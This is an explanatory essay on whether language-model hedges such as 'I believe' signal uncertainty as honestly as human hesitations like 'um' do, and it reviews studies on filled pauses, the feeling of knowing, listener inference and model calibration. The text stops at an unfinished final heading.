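# Whether Language Model Hedges Can Signal Uncertainty as Honestly as Human Hesitations

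## Hedges, hesitations and what makes a signal honest

People who are unsure of what they are saying often pause, say "uh" or "um", or add a phrase such as "I think", and listeners take these as signs of doubt. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write similar phrases, but these may not reflect any uncertainty inside the model. Whether they do matters to people who rely on these systems. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the models' wrong answers in its tests contained no hedge.

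*Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) quotes a student who was asked which sport the Stanley Cup belongs to. The student stayed silent for 1.4 seconds, said "um", waited another second and answered "hockey". A language model asked the same question might write "I believe it is hockey". Both answers are correct, and both sound a little unsure. The student's "um" came during a delay that probably arose because the answer had not yet come to mind, so the hearer learns something about the student's memory. A reader who sees only the model's sentence cannot tell whether the model's calculations put hockey just slightly ahead of another sport or whether "I believe" is a habit of phrasing, attached to an answer the model would give every time.

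### Terms

A hesitation, or disfluency, is a break in fluent speech, such as a silent pause, a repetition or a drawn-out syllable. A pause voiced with "uh" or "um" is a filled pause. (Clark and Fox Tree dislike that name, because they hold that "uh" and "um" are words and not pauses with sound in them.)

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". Many papers use the term "epistemic markers" instead, which also covers words that strengthen a claim, like "certainly". In *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024) repeat an older distinction between hedges that blur the content of a claim ("sort of purple") and hedges that weaken the speaker's commitment to it ("I think his feet were blue"). Only the second kind bears on whether the speaker is sure.

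The feeling of knowing is a person's sense that they would recognise an answer, whether or not they can recall it now. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, studied how people make this judgement when recall fails. In Koriat's (1995) everyday examples, someone asked for the phone number of Woody Allen's parents can reply "I have no idea" without searching for it, while someone who cannot produce a familiar name may still feel that it is on the tip of their tongue. Confidence after answering is a separate judgement. Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, asked participants for both judgements and found that hesitations were associated with low confidence after the answer but not with the feeling of knowing before it.

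The nearest counterpart to these human judgements in a model is internal confidence, which is how strongly the model favours a claim. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they estimate it from the model's probabilities, its repeated answers to the same question, or its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). Expressed confidence is how sure the model sounds, based on its words or a score it states.

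### How a language model comes to write a hedge

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Training shapes the probabilities in several stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of requests and good responses, which turns it into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable.

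A language model learns to produce the words "I believe" in the same way it learns to produce the word "hockey". Pretraining makes the phrase likely in contexts where human writers used it, and the later stages make it more or less likely depending on the example responses and on which responses score well. Unless developers base the examples or scores on the model's own uncertainty, no stage directly requires the phrase to match that uncertainty. The two can still be connected, because when a hedge opens a sentence, often before the model has written its answer, the activations may already contain information about how likely the model is to give a particular answer.

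### Symptoms and signals

Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957) gives the standard account of the difference between a sign that merely reveals something and an act that tells someone something. "Those spots mean measles" is false if the patient does not have measles, and nobody meant anything by the spots. "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full" can be true even if the bus has room, because the conductor may have made a mistake. Grice calls the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* explains natural meaning as a kind of causal relation.

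On Grice's account, to mean something non-naturally, a speaker must intend to produce a belief in the audience and intend the audience to recognise that intention, and the recognition must play a part in producing the belief. One of his examples is a child who feels faint and lets its mother see how pale it is, hoping that she will help. The child wants her to draw a conclusion but has not told her anything, because the pallor is enough evidence by itself. Similarly, a spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure, whereas a deliberate frown conveys displeasure only if the onlooker thinks it is meant to.

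A symptom is an effect that reveals its cause without being meant to, as a limp reveals an injury. A signal is something a speaker produces to tell another person something. Scholars disagree about which of these "um" is. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt treated "uh" as a symptom of trouble in speaking. Others have treated filled pauses as non-linguistic signals, like clearing one's throat, that speakers use to ward off interruption. Clark and Fox Tree argue that they are ordinary English words, with which speakers announce a short delay ("uh") or a longer one ("um"). They argue that speakers have some control over these sounds, and that the symptom view does not explain why English has two of them with different uses. On their account, "um" does not itself mean that the speaker is in doubt. The listener infers doubt by considering why someone who has just heard a question would need to announce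 a delay.

On both Levelt's view and Clark and Fox Tree's, an "um" before an answer usually reflects some difficulty, so their disagreement matters less for honesty than it might seem. Hedges are less closely tied to uncertainty, even among people. Paige and colleagues presume that a speaker's intention shapes a hedge, and intentions vary. A person can say "I think you have the wrong room" to be polite while being quite certain. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people hedge out of politeness more with a manager or a teacher than with an equal.

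A model's hedge fits neither category neatly. It has the wording of a signal, but Grice's account requires a speaker with intentions, and philosophers dispute whether a language model has any. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that communicative intentions settle which conventions govern a word on a given occasion, so text produced without them has no meaning. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the opposite conclusion. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's hedges does not need to settle this dispute. A thermometer has no intentions, but its reading is informative because it rises and falls with the temperature. Here, an honest signal is one that reliably varies with the state it is taken to show. This is weaker than Grice's natural meaning, since an honest hedge can fail to match that state in a single case, and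 it does not require the model to intend to communicate.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the phrase "honest signal" in much this way. In their reading, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one.

### Faithful and factual calibration

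Yona and colleagues compare the confidence a model expresses with its internal confidence. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) calls agreement between them "faithful calibration". Most calibration research has instead studied factual calibration, which compares confidence with how often claims are true. A forecaster has good factual calibration if about 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence turn out to be true. A model can have one kind of calibration without the other.

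A model might answer 60 of a hundred trivia questions correctly, even though its repeated answers to each question agree 90% of the time. If it writes "I am almost certain", the hedge is faithful to its internal confidence but badly overstates its accuracy. Writing "it is more likely than not" would fit its 60% accuracy but misreport how consistent its answers are. No wording can satisfy both standards unless the model itself changes so that its repeated answers vary more on the questions it gets wrong.

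Factual calibration may not be enough, even for a reader who only wants the truth. A model that is right 60% of the time can attach "60% sure" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its readers will have no idea which answers to check. Yona and colleagues add that matching a model's words to its internal state requires only information the model already contains, whereas sorting all true answers from false ones may require more. They offer this limit as a conjecture, and acknowledge the rival view that models do encode the truth and that researchers need better ways to extract it.

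They argue that a model should hedge doubtful answers rather than withhold them, because withholding them also loses many correct answers. They measure confidence scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%, withholding enough doubtful answers to reduce the error rate to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct answers. Hedging the doubtful answers instead could keep those correct answers available.

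The same figures show that a model's internal confidence helps predict whether its answers are correct, but far from perfectly. A faithful hedge passes on the errors in that confidence. In the example of the hundred questions, a reader who trusted every "almost certain" would be wrong forty times. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and look to better knowledge rather than better hedging to reduce them. Faithful calibration is therefore the right test of whether a hedge is honest, but factual calibration is still needed to judge how useful an honest hedge is.

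### Four conditions for an honest hedge

A model's hedge can serve as an honest signal of uncertainty if it meets four conditions:

1. The hedge varies with the model's internal confidence.
2. The internal state helps to cause the hedge.
3. Readers interpret the hedge correctly.
4. The link between hedge and state survives new tasks and pressure to sound sure.

Hedges must vary between answers to signal uncertainty, so a model that hedges everything fails just as a model that hedges nothing does. A disclaimer under every answer may be true, but it doesn't help readers tell which answers are less certain.

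The requirement is causal because two things can vary together without either depending on the other. Suppose a model has learned to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, a shortcut that Yona and colleagues warn about. Models tend to know less about obscure people, so the hedges would often coincide with low internal confidence. But the model would also hedge on an obscure fact it had learned thoroughly, and would not hedge on a low-confidence answer about somebody famous. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, simply because it learned to say so in training. Researchers can test for dependence by intervening on the internal property. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as grounded if changing that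 property would change the report.

A hedge can be honest without much self-knowledge, just as a limp is good evidence of an injury whether or not the walker has thought about it. Three papers describe different ways a model might come to report its own state accurately, and any of them would be enough for an honest hedge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* counts a report as introspection only if the model registers its state internally before putting it into words, and excludes reports that the model could infer from text it has already written. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) accepts a lighter standard, under which a model may work out its own temperature setting from the style of a sample it has just produced. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions that a simple internal detector could trigger an accurate self-description without the model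 representing its state as a state at all.

Whether a hedge is interpreted correctly depends on the reader as much as on the model. In studies reviewed by Ulmer and colleagues, people used and understood the word "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Context also affects the meaning. People took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it described a risk of deafness than when it described an equally common risk of insomnia. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) raises the possibility of a model that writes "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence is high. Such a hedge would vary with the model's internal state and might well be caused by it, but it would mislead nearly everyone who read it.

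The link between a model's hedges and its confidence needs to be durable because nobody can test a model on every question it will get. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, Liu and Cohan found that the internal confidence behind a given phrase was fairly stable within one kind of task but shifted between tasks. A reader who learned how much confidence a model's "probably" reflected on trivia therefore could not safely assume the same for mathematics. Users may also prefer decisive answers, and training that rewards this preference can remove hedges without increasing the model's internal confidence.

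Human hesitations do not automatically meet these conditions either. People say "um" to keep their turn in a conversation and sometimes to give it up, and Clark and Fox Tree note that public speaking courses teach people not to say it. Much of the evidence on how far hesitations still meet the conditions comes from experiments in which psychologists asked people trivia questions and compared how they answered with what they turned out to know.

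## What hesitations reveal about a speaker's search of memory

The psychologists Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark ran the best known of these experiments in 1993. Clark and Fox Tree describe it, as does Finlayson's doctoral thesis, *Testing the roles of disfluency and rate of speech* (2014). Twenty-five students each answered 40 general knowledge questions aloud in a one-to-one conversation. The questions varied in difficulty, but every correct answer was a single word, so the students had no sentence to plan and their delays came mostly from searching memory. They then saw the questions again and rated how confident they were that they could recognise each answer, which measured their feeling of knowing. Finally, they took a multiple-choice test with one correct answer and three wrong ones for each question. Smith and Clark could then compare how a student spoke when answering each question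 with the student's feeling of knowing and actual knowledge.

Students' feeling of knowing correlated with success on the multiple-choice test, even for questions to which they had replied "I don't know". Filled pauses, which Smith and Clark counted together with interjections such as "oh", were more common when a student gave a wrong answer or no answer. When students did answer, filled pauses were associated with a weaker feeling of knowing, whether the answer was right or wrong.

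Students who used no filled pause took 2.23 seconds on average to begin their answer. Those who said "uh" took only slightly longer, at 2.65 seconds, but those who said "um" took 8.83 seconds. The silence after "um" averaged 4.12 seconds, compared with 1.00 second after "uh". Clark and Fox Tree conclude that students could estimate how long an answer would take to retrieve before they had retrieved it.

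### Slow answers and fast "I don't know" replies

Smith and Clark found that when people's feeling of knowing was weak, they were slower to answer but quicker to say "I don't know." This makes sense if people first judge whether a search is worth making and then search only as long as it seems promising. Suppose someone is asked who composed the opera *Fidelio*. If they feel sure they know, the name will often come quickly. If it doesn't, they keep trying because they believe they can find it, so they are slow to say "I don't know." Someone with only a faint feeling of knowing usually gives up at once. When they do answer, it is often because a name turned up after a long search, with little to support it.

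A delay before an answer therefore suggests that the speaker is unsure, but a delay before "I don't know" suggests that the speaker half expected to find the answer and may well recognise it.

*The Feeling of Another's Knowing* (Brennan and Williams, 1995) first replicated the study with the same sequence of questions, ratings and recognition test. Brennan and Williams then played recordings of the replies to listeners to test whether they noticed these cues.

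Yılmaz and colleagues linked hesitations to low confidence but not to the feeling of knowing. They gave 50 participants 40 general knowledge questions, and half of the participants could see the person listening. Participants rated their feeling of knowing immediately after seeing each question, thought aloud while looking for the answer, and then rated their confidence in it. Smith and Clark's students instead made their ratings after trying to answer, when they could remember how hard the search had been. The two results are consistent if hesitations reflect how a search is going more than what the speaker expected before it began, although thinking aloud may also have changed how people hesitated.

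Yılmaz and colleagues also studied hand gestures, because they too may reflect how people monitor their own thinking. Earlier research had found that people gesture more and hesitate less when they can see their listener. The number of hesitations can therefore change with the setting, even if the questions stay the same.

### Where the feeling of knowing comes from

Koriat proposed that people's feeling of knowing an answer they can't recall is inferred from whatever comes to mind during the search, not read directly from memory. In this "accessibility model", someone who cannot recall a name may still retrieve fragments, such as its first letter or a similar name. The more readily such fragments come, the stronger the feeling. People have no separate way of checking whether the fragments belong to the right answer, so wrong fragments can also strengthen the feeling.

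Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested this by sorting general knowledge questions by how readily they bring answers to mind and what proportion of those answers are correct. Some questions readily bring answers to mind, but many of those answers are wrong. For example, nearly everyone can think of an answer to "What is the capital of Australia?", but for many people that answer is Sydney. The model predicts that such questions will produce a strong feeling of knowing in people who do not know the answer, and Koriat presents the results as further evidence for the model.

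The wording of a question can also inflate the feeling of knowing the answer. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter trained people on unfamiliar multiplication problems such as 23 × 27. Before answering each problem, participants quickly judged whether they could recall the answer or would have to calculate it. Their feeling of knowing depended on familiarity with the terms of the question rather than with the answer, although it had at first seemed to rise with actual knowledge. This resembles the rare-name shortcut that can make a model's hedges misleading.

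Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, combined the two explanations by proposing that familiarity acts first. If a question seems familiar enough, people search their memory, and whatever they retrieve adds to the feeling of knowing. If it seems unfamiliar, they hardly search, which would explain the fast "I don't know". They varied the two factors independently in general information questions and found that both strengthened the feeling of knowing.

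An inference from such clues can still be right more often than chance. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe the standard finding as intermediate accuracy, meaning that when people fail to recall something, their feeling of knowing predicts imperfectly whether they will recognise it later. Researchers had found this with materials including nonsense syllables, capital cities and the names of personal acquaintances.

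Several steps therefore separate what a person knows from an "um", and each can introduce errors. What the person has learned affects what comes to mind, which affects how hard the search feels and how long it takes, and the delay may or may not prompt an "um". A hesitation reflects the difficulty the speaker experiences, so it signals a wrong answer only to the extent that difficult searches tend to produce errors. Someone can confidently answer "Sydney" without a pause and be wrong, and the student who took more than two seconds to say "hockey" was right. In language model terms, a hesitation is closer to faithful calibration than to factual calibration.

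Tone of voice may convey a little more about accuracy. Brennan and Williams credit Smith and Clark with showing that speakers reveal their state of knowledge through prosody (the melody, loudness and timing of speech) as well as through filled pauses. When people report aloud on something they have just perceived, their confidence and their accuracy affect loudness, duration and intonation in separable ways and at different moments. Prosody also carries some information about accuracy that the speakers are not aware of. The signal is weak, since automatic classification of accuracy from prosody alone reached at most 60%. Perceptual judgements also differ from searches of memory, so the result may not apply to trivia questions.

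### Other reasons for saying "um"

Trivia experiments remove most of the other causes of hesitation, because the answer is one word and the question has already given the respondent the turn to speak. In ordinary conversation, hesitations are too frequent for most of them to mean that the speaker doubts a fact. Finlayson cites studies that found about six disfluencies per hundred words, including self-corrections.

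People also differ widely in how often they say "uh" and "um". Clark and Fox Tree compared 65 speakers, using more than a thousand words from each. The median speaker produced 17.3 filled pauses per thousand words, but the range ran from 1.2 to 88.5. Because a filled pause is rare for one speaker and comes about every eleven words for another, a listener who does not know the speaker's habits can conclude little from hearing one.

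Speakers often hesitate because they are choosing a word. They hesitate more before words that a reader could not guess from the context. They also seem to hesitate more before rare words, but Finlayson's review suggests that rarity itself may not be the cause. In one experiment, people describing a network of pictures drew out their syllables more before naming objects with rare names, but not when they had seen the names beforehand. Speakers do hesitate more before naming pictures that different people call by different names, which suggests that the difficulty is in choosing between words rather than finding a rare one.

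A study of 47 university lecturers, also described by Finlayson, supports this. The researchers reasoned that a scientist has no synonym for "atom", whereas a humanities lecturer has many ways to talk about beauty. Filled pauses were least frequent in natural science lectures, more frequent in the social sciences, and most frequent in the humanities. In interviews on neutral topics, the three groups hesitated at similar rates. The humanities lecturers presumably said "um" more often in lectures because they had more ways to put a point, not because they were less sure of their subjects.

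Planning what to say next causes hesitation too. Clark and Fox Tree divided speech into stretches, each with a single melodic contour, that roughly correspond to phrases or clauses. Speakers said "uh" or "um" 43 times per thousand opportunities at the boundaries between these stretches, 27 times after the first word and 13 times later. Planning is hardest at the boundary, where the speaker must work out both the message and the grammar.

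Difficulty does not always increase the number of filled pauses. In an experiment by Bortfeld and colleagues that Finlayson reviews, pairs of people described either children's faces or abstract geometric shapes. The shapes should have been harder to describe, and speakers did repeat and correct themselves more, but they produced fewer filled pauses. Bortfeld and colleagues took this to mean that filled pauses have more to do with communication than with planning. Finlayson objects that they did not reconcile this conclusion with other evidence that filled pauses accompany difficulty.

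There is only weak direct evidence for the popular explanation that people say "um" to stop others from interrupting. In the one experiment that Finlayson found on speakers' motives, Lallgee and Cook told some participants that their conversation partner tended to interrupt. The partner, who was working with the experimenters, interrupted three times in the first five minutes and then began talking whenever the participant paused. These participants interrupted more themselves but produced no more filled pauses than a group under no such pressure. A critic pointed out that the experiment assumes people mind being interrupted. Clark and Fox Tree add that people say "uh" and "um" in monologues, where nobody is competing for the turn, and that an "uh" can even invite help, as when an applicant at the end of an interview said "now I have to see the uh" and the interviewer told her whom to see.

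### "Uh", "um" and the length of a delay

Clark and Fox Tree's view that "uh" and "um" are words depends largely on showing that speakers use them differently. Their main evidence came from recordings of 50 face-to-face conversations among British adults, mostly academics, made between 1961 and 1976. Most of the speakers did not know they were being recorded, and Clark and Fox Tree excluded those who did. They also examined answering machine messages and 20 people's accounts of a silent film about pear pickers. The table shows their results alongside those of Smith and Clark's experiment.

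| Type of speech | Delay follows "uh" | Delay follows "um" | Average pause after "uh" | Average pause after "um" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British conversations | 29% | 61% | 0.25 units | 0.68 units |
| Answering machine messages | 33% | 69% | 0.15 units | 0.54 units |
| Film retellings | 76% | 90% | 0.52 seconds | 0.80 seconds |
| Smith and Clark's trivia replies | not given | not given | 1.00 seconds | 4.12 seconds |

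A unit is one beat of the speaker's own rhythm, as trained coders judged it by ear. All the differences are statistically significant except the one between average pauses in the film retellings. "Uh" and "um" differed much less in the delays before them. In the British conversations, delays preceded 34% of "uhs" and 41% of "ums". The choice between the two sounds is therefore more closely related to the delay that follows than to the one before, as Clark and Fox Tree would expect if speakers use the sounds to announce delays.

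They also found that drawing out the sound conveys something separate. Speakers tended to use a long "u:h" or "u:m" when a delay was already under way. The two patterns were independent in the conversations, whereas they should have overlapped if "um" were merely a long "uh".

Pronunciation also suggests that speakers plan "uh", rather than letting it escape as a noise when speech breaks down. They often attach "uh" to the word before it, so that "the uh" comes out as "thee-yuh". To say "thee" instead of the usual "thuh", the speaker must have planned the "uh" before finishing the previous word.

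Even so, speakers don't say "um" or "uh" before most delays. When they made a long pause in the middle of a phrase, they said "um" just before it 21.1% of the time and "uh" 9.6% of the time, so about seven in ten of these pauses had neither. Between phrases, where pausing is more acceptable, the rates were only 4.4% and 1.3%. So although an "um" may be good evidence that a delay is coming, its absence is poor evidence that the speaker is finding things easy.

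Other researchers have challenged the contrast between "um" and "uh". O'Connell and Kowal objected to measuring pauses by ear and instead timed them in recordings of media interviews with Hillary Clinton. They found that usually no delay followed a filled pause, and that when one did, it was not longer after "um" than after "uh". Finlayson defends the judgements by ear because they allow for differences in how fast people talk. He also doubts that a professional speaker, who may simply be better at avoiding trouble, is a good test. Another study found no consistent difference but had only 169 filled pauses, compared with nearly 4,000 in the British conversations. Language Log's *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?* finds it strange that Clark and Fox Tree gave only a supporting role to Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls about 16 times the size of their main one.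 Clark and Fox Tree had said that Switchboard did not mark pauses.

Finlayson concludes that, on balance, the evidence favours a link between which sound a speaker makes and how long the delay lasts, but notes that this does not prove that speakers choose "um" to announce a long wait. People who expect a long delay might prefer to close their mouths while they wait, which would turn "uh" into "um". Brennan and Williams found no support for a contrast in meaning between the two sounds. These findings are compatible, because speakers can use the two sounds differently without listeners understanding them to mean different things.

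### Testing whether hesitations are designed

A tendency to say "um" before a delay would look much the same whether it was a signal or a symptom. To tell them apart, Finlayson used three criteria that Kraljic and Brennan set out in 2005 for deciding whether speakers design a feature of speech for their listeners:

1. Speakers produce the feature reliably and spontaneously in conversation.
2. Listeners can interpret it.
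3. It varies with what the speaker intends in the situation or towards the listener.

The third criterion is the most important, because symptoms can meet the first two. Kraljic and Brennan applied all three to instructions such as "Put the dog in the basket on the star". This can mean that the dog now in the basket should go on the star, or that the dog should go into a basket that is on the star. Speakers lengthened different words depending on which meaning they intended, and eye movements showed that listeners used the difference. But speakers did this just as much when the objects in view already made the meaning obvious, so they did not seem to be doing it for their listeners' benefit.

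Finlayson judged that hesitations meet the first two criteria and ran two tests of the third. In the first, 24 students named blurred pictures in a grid, once alone and once with a partner who had to arrange a matching set. To keep the solo version from feeling like communication, the experimenter told the students it was for collecting speech sounds for a synthesiser and left the room. If people use hesitations to manage a conversation, they should hesitate less when alone.

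The students adapted to their partner by picking up unusual names the partner had used. Their odds of hesitating were also nearly seven times as high for pictures that were hard to name as for easy ones. But the partner's presence made no significant difference to how often they hesitated, even when Finlayson combined the results with those of an earlier experiment that used clear pictures.

This is better evidence about hesitations in general than about "um". Most of the hesitations were silences or drawn-out syllables, and there were only 50 filled pauses in the whole experiment, 24 from students working alone and 26 from students with a partner. Finlayson also considers two ways the results could fit the view that hesitations are signals. The exchanges may have been so orderly that nobody needed to hold a turn, or people may have been so used to conversation that they kept signalling when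 alone. He prefers the simpler explanation that hesitations are symptoms.

Finlayson's second test used the Map Task Corpus, recorded conversations in which one person describes a route on a map and the other tries to draw it. Some pairs could see each other and others could not, and people worked with both friends and strangers. Speakers who could not see their partner did not use more filled pauses, although Finlayson had reasoned that they would rely on them more without eye contact or nods to manage turns. Whether the partner was a friend also made no difference. The person giving directions, who had the harder task, had almost twice the odds of producing a filled pause as the person following them. These results fit the view that filled pauses are a symptom of difficulty, although they could also be a signal that speakers use in the same way with everyone.

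*Fillers as Signals* (2014) provides opposing evidence from a task closer to Smith and Clark's. Participants answered questions from either a human or a computer partner, and they produced many more filled pauses for the human. A second experiment showed that another person's presence had a small effect but could not account for this large difference. If "um" were purely a by-product of searching memory, its frequency should depend on the questions and not on who asks them.

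The two sides may be closer than their labels suggest. Difficulty could create the need for a pause, while the social setting affects whether the speaker fills it with an "um". If so, how often a person says "um" depends on their audience as well as their difficulty, and comparing their "ums" across two settings could mislead even if each one marks a real delay. In *Trouble in Mind*, Barr proposes that hesitations are a kind of "vocal gesture" that, like hand movements, can give listeners insight into what is going on in a speaker's mind.

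## What listeners conclude from hesitations

In their second experiment, Brennan and Williams played the replies from their trivia test to listeners, who rated how likely each speaker was to know the correct answer. Psychologists call this judgement the feeling of another's knowing. Listeners gave lower ratings to speakers who took longer to begin an answer or ended it on a rising tone, but a longer delay before "I don't know" raised the rating.

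A slow spontaneous answer may also be quiet or implausible, so for a third experiment Brennan and Williams edited recordings to make the reply come after either one second or five, with either silence or a filled pause before it. Listeners rated answers lower and "I don't know" higher after the longer delay, and also when the delay contained a filled pause instead of silence. Corley and Hartsuiker (2003), in *Hesitation in speech can… um… help a listener understand*, note that the silent pauses were just as long as the filled ones, so listeners were reacting to the "um" as well as to the wait.

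Both effects make sense if listeners take a delay or an "um" as a sign that the speaker is searching memory. A search makes an answer seem less certain, but it suggests that a speaker who says "I don't know" might still know the answer, because people seldom search for long unless they expect to find something. An "um" may be stronger evidence of a search than silence, because it suggests that the speaker is working on a reply, while a silent speaker could have been distracted.

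Speakers' own ratings show that listeners are right to treat the two kinds of reply differently. Krahmer and Swerts (2005), in *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*, filmed 20 Dutch adults answering 40 factual questions and then asked them to rate their feeling of knowing for each question. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reply | With filled pause | Without filled pause | With delay | Without delay |
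|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| "I don't know" | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The second row is based on fewer people, because these adults failed to give an answer in only 96 of 800 replies. All four differences are statistically significant.

Listeners also respond to hesitations that don't come from doubt. Ozer, Eskenazi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures*, showed people videos of speakers giving directions. Viewers rated hesitant speakers as less knowledgeable than fluent ones. The researchers then repeated the study with an actress who followed a script. Dolan (2025), in *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies*, reports 42 participants in the first study and 43 in the second. The actress's scripted stumbles also lowered her ratings, although her knowledge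 of the route was the same whether she stumbled or spoke smoothly. Hand gestures made no difference in either study. The clips were only two or three sentences long, so viewers had little chance to learn how each speaker normally talked.

### Expecting something hard to say

By tracking where people look, psychologists have found that hesitations affect listeners before a sentence is complete. Arnold, Tanenhaus and colleagues (2004), in *The Old and Thee, uh, New*, gave people spoken instructions about objects on a screen, such as a candle and a camel, whose names begin with the same sounds. Listeners tended to look at the object the speaker had already mentioned after a fluent "the", but at one the speaker hadn't mentioned after "thee, uh". These biases appeared as soon as listeners began to hear the noun, when "can-" and "cam-" were still hard to tell apart.

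In a later experiment by Arnold's group, a hesitation turned listeners' attention to a shape with no ordinary name rather than to an everyday object such as an apple. Speakers do hesitate more before mentioning things that are new to the conversation or hard to name, so listeners' expectations in both experiments matched how speakers usually behave.

A simpler explanation is that "um" makes people pay attention, or gives them time to prepare, without indicating what comes next. Corley and Hartsuiker tested this by asking 32 students to press a button for whichever of two pictures a recording named. One picture in each pair had a common name and the other a rare one. In half the recordings, they inserted the same "um" just before the name. Students took an average of 581 milliseconds to respond after an "um" and 638 milliseconds without one, but the "um" did not help more with rare names than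 with common ones.

In a second experiment, they blurred the pictures that had rare names. The "um" now sped up responses by 78 milliseconds for blurred pictures and 53 for clear ones, a difference too small to be conclusive. Corley and Hartsuiker (2011), in *Why Um Helps Auditory Word Recognition*, later found that people responded faster when a delay came directly before the name than when an equal delay came earlier in the instruction. Some of the benefit of an "um" may therefore come from the extra time it gives listeners just before the name.

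These results are less at odds with the eye-tracking work than they appear, because Arnold and colleagues measured which object listeners expected, whereas Corley and Hartsuiker measured how quickly people acted on a name after hearing it. Barr and Seyfeddinipur (2010), in *The role of fillers in listener attributions for speaker disfluency*, separated the two stages by recording how 92 students moved a computer mouse while listening to descriptions of abstract images. To isolate the effect of "um", they compared it with a cough or sniffle followed by a pause, so that the description always began at the same moment. "Um" drew the mouse towards a new image before the description started, but it did not speed up the students' response to the description.

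### Whose difficulty do listeners consider?

A listener could learn to expect something new after an "um" just by noticing that the two often go together, or could work out what this speaker is likely to find difficult and expect that. The two accounts usually predict the same thing, because people in a conversation have mostly heard the same things mentioned.

Barr and Seyfeddinipur ran an experiment in which an image familiar to the listener was sometimes new to the speaker. In each round, a student heard a speaker describe two of three images twice each. The student then saw one of those two images beside the third, which nobody had described, and heard a new description that began with either an "um" or a cough or sniffle. This description came from either the same speaker or a different one, to whom both images were new.

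When the speaker stayed the same, students moved the mouse about 10% further towards the undescribed image after "um" than after a cough or sniffle. When the speaker changed, "um" had no significant effect, and the slight trend was in the other direction. A learned link between "um" and things new to the listener would have produced the same movement in both cases. Barr and Seyfeddinipur conclude that listeners take the speaker's point of view. They leave open whether speakers say "um" to announce a delay, since listeners could interpret it that way even if speakers didn't intend it.

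In *Inferring difficulty*, Heller, Arnold and colleagues taught 28 people made-up names, such as "plinuk", for some sets of shapes and left another set without a name. In earlier experiments, a hesitation had led listeners to expect an object with no name. But newly learned words take longer to produce than familiar ones, so a speaker in this experiment might well struggle with "plinuk". After a hesitation, participants looked more at the shapes with new names. They had therefore worked out what would be hard to say in an unfamiliar situation, rather than applying a fixed rule that a hesitation signals a nameless object.

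Heller and colleagues also taught participants one name and told them that the speaker had never learned it. Participants did not take this into account, and judged what the speaker would find difficult by which names they themselves had learned. The two studies' results may differ because it is easier to remember who has been talking than to keep track of which words another person knows. Listeners can reason about what a speaker finds difficult, but they sometimes rely on what they find difficult themselves.

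### How children use hesitations

Young children use hesitations to predict what a speaker will name. Kidd, White and Aslin (2011) review eye-tracking studies in which two-and-a-half-year-olds who heard a hesitation before a name anticipated an object that was new to them and to the conversation. They may have learned this association without inferring that the speaker was having trouble, because even infants can learn which sounds tend to occur together.

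In *I Forget What That's Called!*, Orena and White tested for this understanding in 40 children aged about three and a half. Half of them met a puppet called Sally who correctly named everyday objects, such as an apple. The rest met a Sally who could not remember what the same objects were called. Sally's voice then asked the children to look at one of two pictures, one of a familiar object and the other of an unfamiliar one.

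Children who had met the knowledgeable Sally spent 51% of the time looking at the strange object while she hesitated, compared with 42% at the same point in a fluent request. For the forgetful Sally, the figures were 48% and 49%. The children seem to have understood that someone who forgets the word "apple" might hesitate before naming any object. If they had merely learned that strange objects tend to follow "uh", the forgetful Sally's hesitations should also have made them look more at the strange object.

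Anticipating an object is easier than judging how sure somebody is. Krahmer and Swerts showed adults and seven- and eight-year-olds clips of adults answering questions. The viewers rated each speaker's certainty from 0 to 1. Adults' ratings averaged 0.79 when the speaker had a strong feeling of knowing the answer and 0.32 when that feeling was weak. Children's ratings differed much less, averaging 0.66 and 0.47.

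Children were also harder to read as speakers because their cues were less informative. They took longer to answer when their feeling of knowing was weaker, but their filled pauses were not reliably related to it. Some spent more than 30 seconds on a question without showing that they were still thinking. Adults rating the children's answers gave averages of 0.70 and 0.44, a smaller gap than for adult speakers.

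### When hesitations have another explanation

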